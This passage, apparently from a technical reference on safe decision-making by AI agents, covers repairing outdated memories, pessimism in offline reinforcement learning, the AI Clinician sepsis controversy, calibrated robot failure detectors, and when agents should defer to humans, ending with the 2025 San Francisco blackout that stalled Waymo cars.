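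In the game with the reversing direction, two of the three runs found a lasting fix. They replaced the fixed direction in their scripts with a parameter that the agent had to supply each time. On level 6, they tried both directions and found the correct one within a few actions. The third run had only changed the stored value, so it carried the wrong direction into level 6 and failed again. Three runs of one game are too few to estimate the size of the gain.

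*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates a phone or computer and turns each successful run into a short program. In a program for adding a contact, the name and phone number are parameters. Each step begins by checking the screen, for instance to confirm that the "First name" box is visible. If a check fails, the program stops and the full agent takes over. Replaying a program is 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again because it doesn't need a model call at each step. Li also measured a gain of 1.75 to 2.6 completed tasks per benchmark, but this came from a separate safeguard, re-running each new program from the beginning before storing it.

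Parameters work only for values that someone expects to change. Checking that a box is visible would also miss a change in what the service does with the box's contents.

### Repairing the retrieved action

A few outdated commands can make an otherwise good record harmful. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successfully completed household chores, written in an older command format. A 14-billion-parameter model completed 72.4% of tasks without retrieved records and only 20.1% with them. Changing 19 of the 877 lines to the current format raised success to 82.1%. A 72-billion-parameter model completed 87.3% of tasks without records, 69.4% with the old ones and 88.1% with the corrected ones.

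Their full method, MATE, also removes old instructions and shortens the records. It reached 81.3% and 93.3% with about a tenth of the text. It offered no advantage when the records were already in the current format, and on a travel-planning benchmark the full records did better, by up to 4.9 points. The repair is a fixed list of old commands and their replacements. If the list is right, the repair cannot introduce new mistakes, unlike the rewriting that Kim and colleagues tried, but whoever writes the list has to know what changed.

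### Testing before reuse

An agent can discover unknown changes only by checking the current state of the world, which it can do between tasks or just before it acts.

*Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested the first approach at Microsoft. After each task, a second agent with read-only access checks the stored records, for example by querying a database to see whether a field still exists. On 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without notice halfway through, the pass rate was 39% without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with checked memory. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two were ±16 and ±5 points respectively, so the three-point gain could easily be due to chance. Checking between tasks does not keep the user waiting, but it misses anything that changes after the last check.

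Checking just before every action would catch more, but it is expensive and often pointless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that the decision should depend on the action as well as the memory. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a stored delivery address is out of date. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs $10. If a parcel sent to the wrong address is lost, the best choice depends on its value:

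- For a $20 parcel, the expected loss from sending it unchecked is $2. Checking first would cost about $3 on average, so the agent should just send it.
- For a $200 parcel, the expected loss from sending it unchecked is $20. Checking first, and sending only if the check confirms the address, brings the average cost down to about $4.80.
- For a $2,000 parcel, even a confirmed address has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of about $24. That is more than the $10 cost of not sending, so no result of the check would justify sending the parcel. The agent should decline without paying for the check.

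The memory is identical in all three cases. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does.

The AMV-Guard system works out which stored facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and uses this to choose which checks to run. In a simulated set of software tools with deliberately outdated memories, the rate of harmful actions that got through was 66.7% when the agent always went ahead, 23.7% when it checked everything, and 0% with AMV-Guard. Checking everything still let some harmful actions through because some checks were unreliable and some facts could not be checked. AMV-Guard also spent 38% less on checks than checking everything did, but it allowed only 44% of the proposed actions, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything.

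## Choosing an action when the data on it are thin

Even when every record is correct and up to date, an agent may have only a handful of records for one of its options. Trying that option a few more times would soon teach it more, but when errors have serious consequences, it often cannot do so safely and has to choose using the data it has.

*Offline reinforcement learning* studies this problem. The agent learns a policy from a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states, and takes no actions of its own while it learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials and online education as uses, because an accurate simulator of a patient or a student is hard to build and early mistakes would affect real people. The record usually comes from people such as doctors or drivers doing their normal work, and their way of choosing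 actions is called the *behaviour policy*.

### Why the best-looking action is often the least tried

If action A succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, B in 2 of 2 and C in 15 of 25, an agent that compares plain averages picks B. But an action that works only half the time has a 25% chance of succeeding in both of two trials. With 20 such actions, each tried twice, the chance that at least one succeeds both times is 99.7%. After 100 trials of each, the best of the 20 would typically show a success rate of about 59%, much closer to the true 50%.

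Taking the maximum therefore favours actions whose estimates are too high, and the largest errors are usually in the estimates with the fewest data. Estimates that are too low don't cancel this out, because the agent doesn't choose those actions. Each average is unbiased here, and the bias comes from choosing the highest one, whereas in episodic control it came from storing only the best return, which could be a lucky outcome.

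The error grows when decisions come in sequence. Many learning methods repeatedly apply this update:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Each update sets the value of action a in state s to the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The action rated best may be one that nobody took in s′, so a network can only extrapolate its value. If the network overrates that action, the update passes the error back to s, and later updates pass it to the states before s.

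For example, suppose every true value is zero, γ is 0.99, and each maximum adds an error of one point. The estimates are 0.99 too high after one update and about 9.5 too high after ten, and they approach 99 with further updates. An agent in a simulator would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this because it can't try the action.

The effect can be very large in real data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. Over about 450 training runs, the values taken directly from the trained networks were 5 to 131 times as high as those from *fitted Q-evaluation*, which fits a separate value function for the finished policy and uses the action that policy would take rather than the one with the highest estimated value. Fitted Q-evaluation also produces an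 estimate, so the ratio measures how far the two methods disagree, not the exact size of the error.

### Subtracting a margin

*Pessimism* means lowering the estimated value of an action in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of n independent outcomes is likely to be from the true mean. For outcomes between 0 and 1, there is at least a 95% chance that the true mean is above the average minus √(ln(20)/(2n)), where 20 is 1 divided by the 5% risk of error.

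| Action | Successes | Average | Margin | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| C | 15 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The agent now picks A. B would have needed nine successes in nine trials to overtake it. The 95% confidence level applies to each action separately. To cover all three at once, the agent can replace 20 with 60. This lowers A's estimate to 0.56, but A still ranks first.

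If B really is the best action and works 90% of the time, an agent that cautiously chooses A loses about 20 successes in every 100 cases. It also never discovers the mistake, because choosing A adds nothing to B's record. Agents that can experiment often do the opposite and add the margin to the average, so that they try uncertain actions and learn about them. Pessimism gives up that chance to learn in return for protection against a bad action that succeeded twice by luck. It makes sense when a failure means hitting a work crew, but not when it means showing somebody a film they don't like.

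### Pessimism over a sequence of decisions

*Pessimistic value iteration* puts the margin inside the repeated update:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − b(s,a)

V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state, estimated from the record. The penalty b(s,a) is typically c/√n(s,a), where n(s,a) is the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and c depends on the range of possible returns and the confidence required. If the count is zero, the agent assigns the action the lowest possible value. Each update includes the penalties of later steps, so the agent avoids both unfamiliar actions and familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

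Pessimism also reduces the amount of data the agent needs to do nearly as well as a reference policy, such as a good doctor's. If the penalties are large enough, the agent's estimates of all the policies' values are very likely to be below the true values. The agent chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so that policy's true value is at least as high as the estimate for the reference policy. How far the agent can fall short of the reference policy therefore depends only on how uncertain it is about the states and actions along that policy's path.

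In the example, if the margins hold, the action the agent picks is at most about 0.24 worse than A (twice A's margin), however little the agent knows about B and C. If B is the reference instead, the same calculation gives a maximum shortfall of 1.73, which is too large to guarantee anything.

*Coverage* is how well the recorded data represent the states and actions that a policy would visit. Without the penalty, a single overrated action can mislead the agent, so the data would have to cover every policy it might consider. Jiang and Xie call this requirement all-policy coverage and distinguish it from single-policy coverage.

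One common measure of coverage compares how often the policy would reach a situation with how often the record contains it. If a good driver meets closed ramps on 1 trip in 1,000 and the record has them on 1 trip in 100,000, the ratio is 100. If the record has none, the ratio is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that no method can then reliably improve the policy without further assumptions, and recommends that developers estimate coverage before deployment and hold the policy back if coverage is poor.

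Counting works only when states repeat, which camera images almost never do. Two widely used methods achieve a similar effect without counts:

- *Conservative Q-learning* adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises those of recorded actions. An overrated action that never appears in the record is only pushed down.
- *Implicit Q-learning* avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. It replaces the maximum with a value towards the top of the range for recorded actions, and then trains the policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones that did better than expected.

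### The dispute over generalisation

Pessimism keeps an agent close to its recorded experience, so it could prevent the agent from coping with new situations. Several researchers have argued for using as little pessimism as possible. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the structure of the pessimism matters more than the amount.

An agent's choice depends on how its estimates compare. If two actions have values of 0.8 and 0.6, subtracting 10 from both keeps their order, but subtracting 0.3 from only the first reverses it. Stored experience can easily make an agent's pessimism uneven in this way. If a fleet has driven past many closed ramps on the right and few on the left, the penalties will differ between the two sides, even though the situations call for mirror-image manoeuvres.

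Weltevrede and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm that has to move its hand to the centre of a circle. They trained networks with the shoulder at four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and tested them at other angles. The correct joint torques are the same at every angle. In one condition the pessimistic values were also the same at all four points, and in the other they varied. The table gives the average return at the new angles, where 1 is about the maximum.

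| Largest reduction in value | Same at all four points | Different between points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Under certain conditions, pessimism of any size is provably compatible with the best possible performance in new contexts if it respects the symmetry of the task. In some tasks, even mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry guarantees worse performance. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and a clear enough gap between the best action and the rest.

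In ordinary offline learning, the penalties depend on what the recorded data cover, so the developer does not set them directly. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalises a network for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy. With mediocre data from a single shoulder position, implicit Q-learning scored 0.32 at new angles without rotated copies, 0.61 with the copies added to the training data, and 0.85 with the new term. The method requires the developer to know the symmetry in advance, and the experiments cover only one simple task.

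In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do without the uncertainty penalty. Their agent learns several models of how the world responds to its actions. For each imagined step, it draws one of these models at random and learns from the result. It is more likely to draw a model whose predictions are consistent with its current value estimates. Many earlier methods instead lower the value of an action when the predictions of such models differ.

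In the three-action example, an agent that begins by treating every success rate as equally likely would have average estimates of 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.59 for C after the trials. If it chooses the highest average, it picks B, which has about a two-in-three chance of being better than A. That is sensible if only the average result matters, but it gives no extra protection against the roughly one-in-three chance that B is worse, possibly much worse.

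Lin and colleagues call their approach "pessimism-free" and report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. It still penalises straying from a reference policy and limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, so it is cautious in a different way. It also favours models that agree with the agent's own estimates, which is risky because those estimates may be wrong. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since Weltevrede and colleagues tested new versions of a task, while Lin and colleagues are mainly concerned with actions and states outside the record of the same task.

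### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Hospitals have detailed records of these decisions, and nobody can let an untested agent experiment on patients, so sepsis has become a standard test case for offline reinforcement learning.

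The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. They used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering program sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, and each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise. As a safeguard, they excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the data. This resembles pessimism with a fixed cut-off, but by the formula above, five cases still leave a margin of 0.55 on a success rate.

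On a separate set of 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, the learned policy had an estimated value of 84.5, and the doctors' policy 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The learned policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

### Judging a policy on other doctors' decisions

No patient had been treated by the AI Clinician, so its developers had to estimate its value from what happened under the doctors. This is *off-policy evaluation*. Their method, *importance sampling*, gives each patient a weight:

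w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_D(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π_D(a₂|s₂)] × …

Each fraction is the probability that the new policy π would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors' policy π_D would. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's recommendations therefore count for more. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns.

Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each step, and the new policy always chooses the first. After one step, half the patients still match the policy, each with a weight of 2. After 13 steps, one patient in 8,192 still matches, with a weight of 8,192. Unless the new policy is very close to the doctors' policy, the number of patients needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon.

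The *effective sample size* measures how much of the record still contributes. A common formula is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal and falls to about 1 if a single patient has nearly all the weight. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler measure, the number of patients with a weight above zero. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. For a sepsis policy of the same general kind, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, the count was only 167.

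Their experiments also produced the errors expected from the three-action example. The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so minimal treatment, which was rarely tried, looked better than aggressive treatment, which was known to have poor outcomes. One value estimate from the learned model was about 70, although saving every patient would give only about 50.

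A policy of never giving either treatment scored best under one evaluation method, because the only patients who matched it were healthy enough to need neither. Gottesman and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendation, both for a random policy and for the no-treatment policy. The same pattern in the AI Clinician's results is therefore weak evidence that its doses were better.

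In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a zero-drug policy also beat the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's own evaluations. They argued that when patients died despite good care, their deaths lowered the doctors' score but barely affected the score of a policy that would have treated them differently. They built their own version of the system from the data of 5,366 patients. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours, it advised no treatment during much of that time.

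Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug estimate was misleading because it used only the healthiest patients. They said the AI Clinician could not be exploiting the same bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They objected that the critics had used different patients and a different model, and that one patient's chart proves little. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. They also said the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

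The reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician simply learned to withhold drugs, and the critics' single patient is weak evidence. But the reply also confirms that the evaluation method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors. A 5% match at each step offers little reassurance either, because a patient counts fully only if the policy matches over the whole stay.

### Clinical results since 2025

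Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an agent to make a much narrower decision, whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients and tested it on several other groups, including 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. In those hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the agent's choice.

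Reducing 25 actions to two makes good coverage easier, and testing at other hospitals makes it less likely that the result reflects one hospital's habits. But every comparison was retrospective, and the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. Either could be a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide to the study for clinicians, gives an example E-value of 1.46. The usual formula gives the same value for an odds ratio of 0.81 when the outcome is common. A factor that made treatment in line with the rule about one and a half times as likely and lowered the risk of death by about a third could account for the finding. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier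 vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A high E-value can also give false reassurance. In Rhee's stroke study, one version of the learned policy appeared to improve on doctors' choices, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. But the reward depended largely on how ill patients were when they arrived. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from their initial condition, the estimated gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, about 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but that is too little to explain the fall. Doctors chose some treatments 35 times as often as others, and the effective sample was 0.21% of the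 patients, or about 94 people, even though each episode had just two decisions.

Sepsis records can also mislead an agent when doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, because the records then show falling vasopressor doses in a dying patient, often without giving the reason. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that guidelines advise the opposite for patients still under active treatment, and that standard evaluation can miss a policy that copies this pattern. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients by looking for vasopressors that stopped shortly before death.

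Matching cases remain scarce even with newer models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested policies on 500 held-out patients. The effective sample size was 2.1 for an unmodified language model and 1.0 for a policy that chose at random. The study also used fitted Q-evaluation, which does not need whole trajectories to match but still depends on a fitted model and good coverage.

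Gottesman and colleagues recommend that developers stay with treatments doctors have often given and with policies close to current practice, because there are enough data to evaluate those. But a much better treatment that is rarely tried, like action B, then stays untested. A randomised trial can supply the missing data. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute with waiting until the dose reaches 0.4. Both thresholds are within current practice, and doctors can depart from them when a patient needs something else. The trial tests the earlier start that Kalimouttou and colleagues' rule recommends, though not the rule itself. The rule would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose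 of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the doctors.

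## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and stopping or asking for help

A pessimistic agent picks the safest of its own options, but at the closed ramp none of them may be safe enough. *Deferral* means stopping, falling back to a safe action or asking a human instead. To defer at the right moments, an agent needs a signal that something is wrong and a threshold for acting on it.

### Signals of trouble

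The simplest sign that a situation is unfamiliar is a large distance between it and the nearest stored ones. The agent can measure this distance the same way it does when retrieving cases. A vehicle on fire would be far from everything in memory, but so would something harmless, such as traffic cones in a new colour.

*Disagreement* within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, can signal an unfamiliar situation. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. If some learned to brake for cones and others for closure signs, they would disagree at a ramp with cones but no sign. If they all learned the same wrong cue, they agree and give no warning. For example, the agents in a CoinRun ensemble would probably all run past the coin.

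Running many networks takes a lot of computation, so developers often sample several actions from a single policy and measure how much they vary. But variation can be harmless, since a robot may pass an obstacle equally well on either side. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore measure entropy, which is low when the actions cluster around a few options and high when they scatter.

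*Prediction error* can also show that an observation is unfamiliar. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights converts each observation into numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce those numbers on familiar observations. The second network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations because it wasn't trained on them.

The easiest signal of an unfamiliar situation to obtain is the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its output. Ordinary training does not ensure that this probability falls when the situation is new.

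*SAFE* (2025) compares such signals on robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. All the tasks were new to the detectors.

| Signal | OpenVLA model | π0-FAST model | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
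| Confidence in the least certain part of the output | 53.8% | 69.4% | not available |
| Prediction error | 46.9% | 81.6% | 66.0% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 65.4% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 69.5% | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| Trained failure detector | 73.5% | 80.4% | 78.0% |

The detector in the last row is a small network trained on the robot model's internal activations from successful and failed runs. It can work on new tasks because failing runs from different tasks produce similar activations.

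None of these signals reliably detects a situation that looks familiar but whose rules have changed, because a score based only on the observation is the same for two scenes that look identical.

Predicting the result of an action before taking it helps a little. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that a scene can look normal even though the robot's next action will cause a failure. Their monitor predicts how the scene will change after that action and scores the prediction. When they fed the predictor actions from other runs of the same task, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) fell from 76% to 67%. But the predictor, like the agent, learned the rules as they were before any change, so a later change would mislead it. Comparing the prediction with what actually happens would expose the change,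 but only after the agent has acted, which is soon enough for a small push on a cart but too late for a drive through the gap.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A score needs a cut-off. *Conformal prediction* sets one from past runs without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. With 99 successful runs that played no part in training, the steps are:

1. Record the highest score in each run and sort the 99 numbers.
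2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, such as 5%.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of runs and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Take the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new run goes above it.

If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 100th among all 100 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

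The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it while catching about 5% of failures. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the true rate for one set of 99 runs could easily be 3% or 7%.

Very strict targets need a lot of data. With 99 scores and a target of 0.5%, the formula puts the threshold at the 100th smallest score, which does not exist. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the threshold to infinity in such cases, so the alarm never sounds.

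### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The ranking argument fails if the new runs come from a different environment. Even successful runs then tend to look unusual and score higher, so more than 5% of them cross the threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues set a target false-alarm rate of 20%, and their detector's actual rate was 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on new ones.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found the same problem with FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successes. They tested real robots with a crumpled towel, an unfamiliar spatula on the table, or a green towel where training had used white and grey ones. With thresholds from the familiar settings, most of the signals they tried did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. The same kind of threshold still worked in simulation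 when they moved a camera by 10 cm. Thresholds based on successful runs in each new setting worked better on the robots, but a car that has never encountered a closed ramp has no such runs.

A developer can also calibrate on deliberately altered cases. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a *SAFE* detector. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose in all four settings. The largest gain was from 0.41 to 0.54, on a real robot. But flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73 there, so the improved detector was still poor. As with the coin, the method depends on somebody thinking of the right alterations.

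Podolinsky and colleagues' own remedy is a procedure that tests many candidate thresholds against two targets at once, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught before they happen. If the calibration data can't support both, it returns no threshold. With targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught early, it returned a threshold in 7 of 14 experiments. All seven thresholds met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, five met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target. With a false-alarm target of 10%, the procedure never returned a threshold.

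A refusal before deployment is useful information, but it can't protect against a later shift because the procedure uses only the calibration runs.

### How well robot failure detectors work

The following results come from different robots, tasks and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Detector | Accuracy | Time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, taking the best signal in each setting | On average, before a successful run would have finished |
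| *SAFE* | 78% chance of scoring a failed run above a successful one, on new tasks | Early in the run, potentially before the failure |
| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | 91% of failures caught, false alarms on 35% of successes | 30% of the way through the time allowed, for failures it caught |
| ReAP, Liu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy of 80% in simulation | 40% of the way through the run, counting a missed failure as 100% |
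| VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues | On new tasks, 62% of failures caught early, false alarms on 37% of successes | Before or at the moment of failure |

FIPER raises an alarm only if, over several steps, the observations are both unfamiliar and accompanied by sampled actions that vary widely. Requiring both signals is meant to avoid alarms about novelty that the robot can handle. With the same thresholds, raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes. The conformal guarantee does not cover the kind of threshold used by the version in the table. A version that it does cover reduced false alarms to 16%, but caught only 72% of failures and typically raised the alarm 47% of the way through a run.

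FIPER's early warnings may not carry over to other robots. When Liu and colleagues tested it on their own four combinations of robot model and tasks, its balanced accuracy was similar to before, at about 77%, but its alarms came later, on average 60% of the way through a run. This is partly because they counted each missed failure as an alarm at 100%.

An alarm is useful only if it comes before the damage. Podolinsky and colleagues had a language model mark the moment of failure in each video, then trained their detector only on the footage before that moment. Training on later footage teaches a detector to recognise a bowl that has already been dropped, which doesn't help prevent the drop. On LIBERO-X, their main simulated benchmark, the other ways of labelling failed runs lowered early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

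The robots in these experiments failed often. More than half of the calibration runs in Podolinsky and colleagues' main tests were failures. If a fleet failed once in 1,000 trips, a detector with FIPER's error rates would raise about 380 false alarms for each failure it caught, and someone would have to respond to all of them.

### When deferring is worth it

An agent should defer when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of deferring:

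p × (cost of failure) > (cost of deferring)

Here p is the probability of failure if the agent acts. At the ramp, the penalty for hitting the work crew is 1,000,000 points. If the penalty for stopping to ask a remote operator is 50, the car should ask whenever p is above 50/1,000,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. A car that is 99.9% sure of the gap should still ask, because its 0.1% risk is 20 times the threshold.

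No detector described here comes close to measuring a risk that small. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 comparable passes without an accident. Even a conformal threshold with an error rate of 0.00005 would need at least 19,999 calibration runs, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues had between 158 and 209 in their main tests. With stakes this high, the absence of an alarm is not sufficient reason to proceed. A fixed rule, such as never passing a closure sign without confirmation, is easier to defend.

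The penalty for deferring must include the danger of the *fallback*, the action the agent takes instead. A robot arm over a table can usually freeze safely, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. If that risk is 1 in 10,000 and the crash would be as bad as the one the car stopped to avoid, it adds 100 points to the penalty, and the threshold for deferring triples to 0.00015. Slowing down early reduces the penalty because the car can then stop before the cones or pull over.

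The right fallback also depends on what is going wrong. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, so that a designer can choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a person. On new simulated tasks, its top three predictions included the correct type 56% to 60% of the time, with all types weighted equally. Always naming the three most common types would have scored 39% to 43%. A designer could prepare for the most dangerous of the three predicted types, but the actual type would be missing from them in about four cases out of ten.

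### What theory says about asking for help

Plaut and colleagues, whose definition of catastrophe this reference uses, studied whether an agent could learn to avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance of doing so.

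Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps has regret approaching 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. To prove this, they place all possible situations on a line and cut it into many short sections. The safe action in each section is unrelated to the safe action in the others, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. With enough sections, the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over many steps these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

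The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then combines two habits:

- *Learning which policy to follow.* The agent gives every candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of candidates that would have acted differently. At other steps, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights. This limits how many mistakes it makes.
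- *Asking when a case is unfamiliar.* Before taking the chosen action, the agent finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took that same action. If even that case is too far away, it asks. This limits how bad any one mistake can be.

Over time, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero. The second habit is a novelty detector, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that other novelty detectors could measure the distance.

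The bounds show how slow this can be. If n numbers describe each situation, over T steps the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent could ask up to 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and up to about 720,000 when n is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. These are upper limits, so an agent might ask far fewer questions in practice, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

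The result also depends on the mentor, because it guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor is reckless, the guarantee is worthless. Plaut and colleagues write that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, and they rely on the assumption about similar cases, which can fail in the example of the door with two keys.

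Their first model left out the lasting effects of ordinary actions. A driver who takes the wrong exit is in a different place afterwards, even if nobody gets hurt. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to settings with these effects, where the agent must also earn a high reward and never gets to start again. They proved that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks can both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

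In both models, the mentor answers at once, however many questions arrive.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports that the outage disabled hundreds of traffic signals. Videos described in Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

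According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. On the day of a large power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses, adding to congestion on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

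Asking was probably reasonable for each car on its own, but the requests all had the same cause. A help centre that can answer 40 requests a minute might normally get 10. If an outage raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. If an agent still sets the penalty for asking at 50 points, that figure is wrong, because the car will now spend those 15 minutes in an intersection, perhaps in front of a fire engine.

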